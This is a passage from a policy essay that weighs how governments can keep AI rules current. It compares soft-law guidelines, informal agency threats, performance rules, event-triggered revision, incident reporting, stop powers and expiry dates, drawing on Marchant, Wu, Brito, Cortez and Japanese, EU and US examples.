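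Dickinson concludes that governments should mostly rely on general law, such as fraud and negligence law, and let courts adapt it case by case. He argues that legislators can't gather enough information about a changing industry and that large companies will shape whatever rules legislators write.

Dickinson's example is a real warning, but it supports his conclusion less well than he suggests. The trouble came from a broad phrase, not a technical specification, so the example also weakens the case that broad wording ages well. As computers changed, the phrase came to cover conduct that nobody had meant to punish. The courts, which Dickinson trusts most, left the problem unsolved for decades, as American appeals courts disagreed about the phrase until the Supreme Court chose a reading. Negligence lawsuits also usually begin after somebody has been harmed, which is late if the harm is an attack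 on a hospital.

Legislators can also correct mistakes faster than this history suggests. The EU amended its AI Act in a little over eight months, but that was mostly a postponement. Repealing a duty that powerful companies had learned to use to their advantage would be harder.

### Whether guidelines lead to law or replace it

Gary Marchant, who studies law and emerging technology at Arizona State University, accepts that guidelines are imperfect because nobody can directly enforce them, but thinks waiting for legislation would be worse. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls experts insisting that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet fifteen years later the United States still had no statute specific to it.

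Marchant also describes how a guideline can gain force. Once an industry accepts a set of principles, a court may hold a company liable for damage caused by ignoring them, and insurers may refuse to cover companies that do. Leading journals publish stem-cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards, which gives scientists a strong reason to comply. Frontier AI has no equivalent of those journals, since a developer can sell a model without anyone's approval, and Marchant doubts that companies will follow guidelines that reduce their profits.

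The nanotechnology example can also support the opposite conclusion. Guidelines may have filled a gap that legislators would never have filled, or they may have made legislation seem unnecessary. Marchant notes that makers of self-driving vehicles have a reason to follow voluntary standards, which is to avoid formal regulation. If so, the standards work partly because they put off regulation, and they would probably work less well if companies stopped believing it might come.

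*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of studies, supports that last point. It found many reports of companies changing their behaviour because they expected regulation, before anyone could enforce it. It also warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company satisfies officials with committees and paperwork that don't reduce any risk. A government that judges a guideline by how many committees companies set up could therefore conclude that it is working when it has changed very little.

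American lawyers have debated a more forceful kind of informal rule. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends regulators who use warnings instead of formal rules when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear. A formal rule made then might last for decades despite being based on poor information, while doing nothing would leave the public without a voice at a critical time. The warnings Wu had in mind were letters, speeches and private meetings in which regulators tell companies what to do. His argument therefore applies better to the White House's request to OpenAI in June 2026 than to an advisory guideline.

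Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replies that Wu offers a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry and American law already allows emergency rulemaking. His main objection is that threats leave officials unconstrained by predictable procedures. The events of 2026 partly support him. An emergency rule would have been public from the start, and every developer could have learned from it what the government expected. The letter to Anthropic became public only because Bloomberg published it.

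In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) worries less about whether informal measures are fair than about what happens after agencies adopt them. He compares two American agencies that began with such measures. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a tentative approach to software in medical devices in the late 1980s and kept it even as computers changed radically. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used threats to stop internet providers from blocking services, then replaced the threats with binding rules. Cortez concludes that an informal first step can become a weak default, which often lasts until a disaster revives interest in regulation. He argues that agencies should use guidance only briefly before taking binding action.

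The FCC, Cortez's successful case, took six years to move from informal principles to binding rules. By Brito's account, its chairman told the industry in 2004 to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The agency investigated a small telephone company, which made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000. In 2010 a court threw out the agency's action against a larger company, Comcast, because the agency lacked jurisdiction, and the agency adopted binding rules later that year. The informal stage ended partly because Comcast refused to go along.

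Japan's experience fits Cortez's pattern in a milder form. The government's advisers proposed adding penalties to the 2025 AI law only after Mythos and the summer's break-ins, which came close to the external shock Cortez describes. The delay was much shorter than the FDA's. The 2025 law may have helped shorten it, since officials could show that they had tried asking first.

### How many guidelines had any enforcement

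The best count of AI soft law comes from a database that Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez describe in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Their team found 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, including principles, standards, codes and guidelines, and classified each by up to 107 variables and themes. Governments and other public bodies wrote 36 percent of them. About 90 percent of all the programmes date from 2017 or later.

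Gutierrez and Marchant found that only about 30 percent of the programmes publicly mentioned any enforcement or implementation mechanism. Their broad definition included internal mechanisms, such as an ethics committee or a set of indicators, as well as external ones, such as a third-party review, so a programme could qualify without any outside check.

The figure shows that most AI guidelines included no explanation of how to get people to follow them. It doesn't show that the other 30 percent worked, because the database records what the documents contain, not what companies did. It might also miss unwritten pressure, such as a customer who insists on compliance. The database ends in 2019, before ChatGPT and every AI guideline in the table, so today's share could be higher or lower. The October 2027 date in Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions suggests that some recent authors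 think harder about uptake.

### What faster guidance costs the public

Officials can publish guidance quickly partly because they can skip steps that a law would require. Critics believe some of those steps protect the public. Dickinson argues that American rulemaking has become so slow that agencies turn to guidance and informal enforcement instead, which makes the agencies less transparent and accountable.

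This came into dispute in March 2026, after President Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to issue a policy statement on AI. In *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), the think tank TechFreedom wrote to the commissioners asking them to seek public comments first. It reminded them that Trump's own 2019 executive order had told agencies to take public input into account when writing guidance, where appropriate, and to treat guidance as non-binding in practice as well as in law.

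The same question arises in Japan, where the ministries consulted the public on version 1.0 of their guidelines but apparently only panel members on version 1.2. The formula gives a rough estimate of the delay from restoring public comments. A month of consultation adds a month to D, and therefore to both the average and the longest wait. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 21 percent during that month. That delay seems acceptable in an ordinary year. It would be harder to justify when attackers already have the new ability, but then the government could publish first and consult afterwards, as Singapore did with its framework for agents.

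### Performance rules with stronger enforcement

Some Japanese advisers want both more flexible rules and more force. On 29 June 2026, seven members of the government's regulatory reform council submitted an opinion, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues, 2026). They proposed that ministries replace detailed specifications with required levels of performance and safety, prescribe as few methods as possible, and keep revising the rules quickly.

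The members wrote that this should not simply mean deregulation. They wanted ministries to add or strengthen rules where risks required it, and thought better enforcement was extremely important for performance-based rules to work. They also thought Japan's enforcement in digital technology and AI was in some respects weak by international standards, and wanted stronger sanctions and more staff. Their reasons were partly commercial, since foreign technology companies were launching AI services in Japan without clearly settling whether the services were legal, while companies that checked first could wait years for an answer.

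Ochiai and colleagues described a circular requirement that delays such answers: a ministry will not permit a trial until a company proves that its product is safe, but the company needs the trial to collect the proof. Japan's regulatory sandbox is meant to solve this, yet the responsible minister told parliament that companies waited about eight months on average between first asking for advice and getting a trial plan approved. At the 3.6-month doubling time, the time horizon would grow almost fivefold during that wait.

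The opinion carries weight because reform councils usually hear from companies that want fewer rules, and these members also asked for stronger enforcement. But it is only an opinion, and it mostly concerns products such as self-driving cars and medical AI. The members also suggested giving companies that follow official guidelines some assurance about their legal position. This could greatly increase uptake, but if a guideline were out of date, the government would be protecting companies that took outdated precautions.

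### Revision triggered by tests or incidents

A government could revise its guidelines in response to events instead of on a fixed schedule. The wait for new guidelines would then be the time needed to notice the event plus the drafting time. If noticing takes one month and drafting three, the wait is four months. With the same drafting time, the average wait is nine months under a yearly cycle and 4.5 months under a quarterly one, so revising after events would save little time if the government already revised quarterly.

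Researchers have begun to recommend such triggers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top mark only to policies under which specific technical advances prompt a review. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on AI in robots, proposes measuring how long officials take to learn of incidents and how long they then take to respond. It also proposes pilot projects to test adjustable thresholds.

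*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) gives the most detailed version, written for governments that use AI themselves. Officials would decide in advance which abilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. They would also review the whole arrangement, including near misses, every three or six months. Only prepared measures like these remove drafting time, because officials have already written the text. But officials must choose the response before they know much about the danger, which is half of Collingridge's dilemma. Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested the framework.

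None of the AI guidelines in the table came with a published trigger for its own revision. The closest examples apply to models or companies rather than to the guidelines themselves. The US order of June 2026 sends a model to review if it passes a classified hacking threshold, and signatories of the EU's code promise to reassess risks after a serious incident. A capability trigger can also fail when officials need it. When METR added Mythos to its chart, it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it could not have reliably determined whether the model had passed a trigger set at 24 hours. Governments would probably need several triggers, including some based on incidents.

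### Binding duties with guidance that officials can revise

Many governments already combine a broad, binding duty with guidance that officials can change. The EU does this for frontier models and drones, Britain did it for banks, and Japan does it for crypto exchanges through their industry association. This lets an authority act under the duty on the first day and explain the details later.

The record on revision is disappointing. European officials were slow to revise their drone method and gave the AI code of practice low priority. They had the power to revise both quickly but no deadline. A binding duty to review the guidance within, say, three months of a serious incident would address that gap without fixing the content in law.

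Enforcement may also depend on officials' discretion. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares the requirements of the EU's AI Act after two kinds of serious incident. If the incident involves a high-risk AI system, the authority must respond with measures such as a recall. If it involves a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the developer must investigate and propose a response, and the Commission may decide what to do. This discretion is sensible when nobody yet knows the right remedy, but it also lets the Commission do nothing for a long time.

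### Incident reports and the power to stop a model

Incident reporting shortens the first interval, the time it takes to notice a problem, and all the later intervals depend on that one. The EU already requires reporting from developers of the most advanced models, and Japan's working group wants to require it for serious harm. But OpenAI did not submit the required report about RubyGems. A reporting duty works only if a company recognises an incident, admits it and fears the consequences of not reporting it.

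*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of powers to halt AI systems, finds that most laws leave the state dependent on others in this way. Only two risk-based triggers in the laws it examined did not rely on the company. South Korea's applies when harm to life or body is imminent, and a transitional provision in Vietnam applies when the authority itself decides that serious harm exists. Under the other laws, an outside authority can act only after somebody has detected a breach.

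South Korea's trigger is independent but narrow. A break-in at a software platform that endangered nobody's life would probably not meet it. The study also notes that AI laws, unlike older safety laws, give bystanders no formal role as a source of knowledge. This gap seems easy to close, since a law could require an authority to open an inquiry when a victim reports an attack. Hugging Face, for example, was in a good position to describe an attack on its own systems.

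Emergency powers have had one major test, the American export controls on Anthropic, which took effect within hours but rested on no published standard. A power designed for such emergencies could keep most of that speed and be somewhat less arbitrary if each order expired after a short time unless the agency published its reasons. The controls on Fable lasted eighteen days, so under a fourteen-day limit the Commerce Department would have had to publish its reasons to keep them in place that long.

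### Expiry dates and deadlines

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, wants every future AI regulation to include an expiry date and mandatory reviews, so that old rules don't survive by default. Cortez likewise suggests that agencies worried about acting too early could put time limits on their rules. None of the AI regimes in the table has yet reached an expiry date. Japan's AI Act has a review clause, but the Act stays in force whatever the review finds.

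Past government deadlines suggest that what happens automatically when a deadline passes matters more than the date. The EU amended its AI Act in time because the old rules for high-risk uses would otherwise have taken effect. Nothing happened automatically when the FAA missed Congress's deadlines for its drone rule.

A rule with an expiry date lapses if legislators can't agree on a replacement, which gives companies that dislike the rule a reason to encourage disagreement. This default is acceptable for an emergency ban, which the government should have to keep justifying, but it would be a poor one for a duty to report incidents, which stays useful as models improve. For detailed guidance, it might be better if companies could no longer rely on an edition after a year. They would then have to show by other means that they met the underlying goal, which would give them a reason to want the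 next edition on time.
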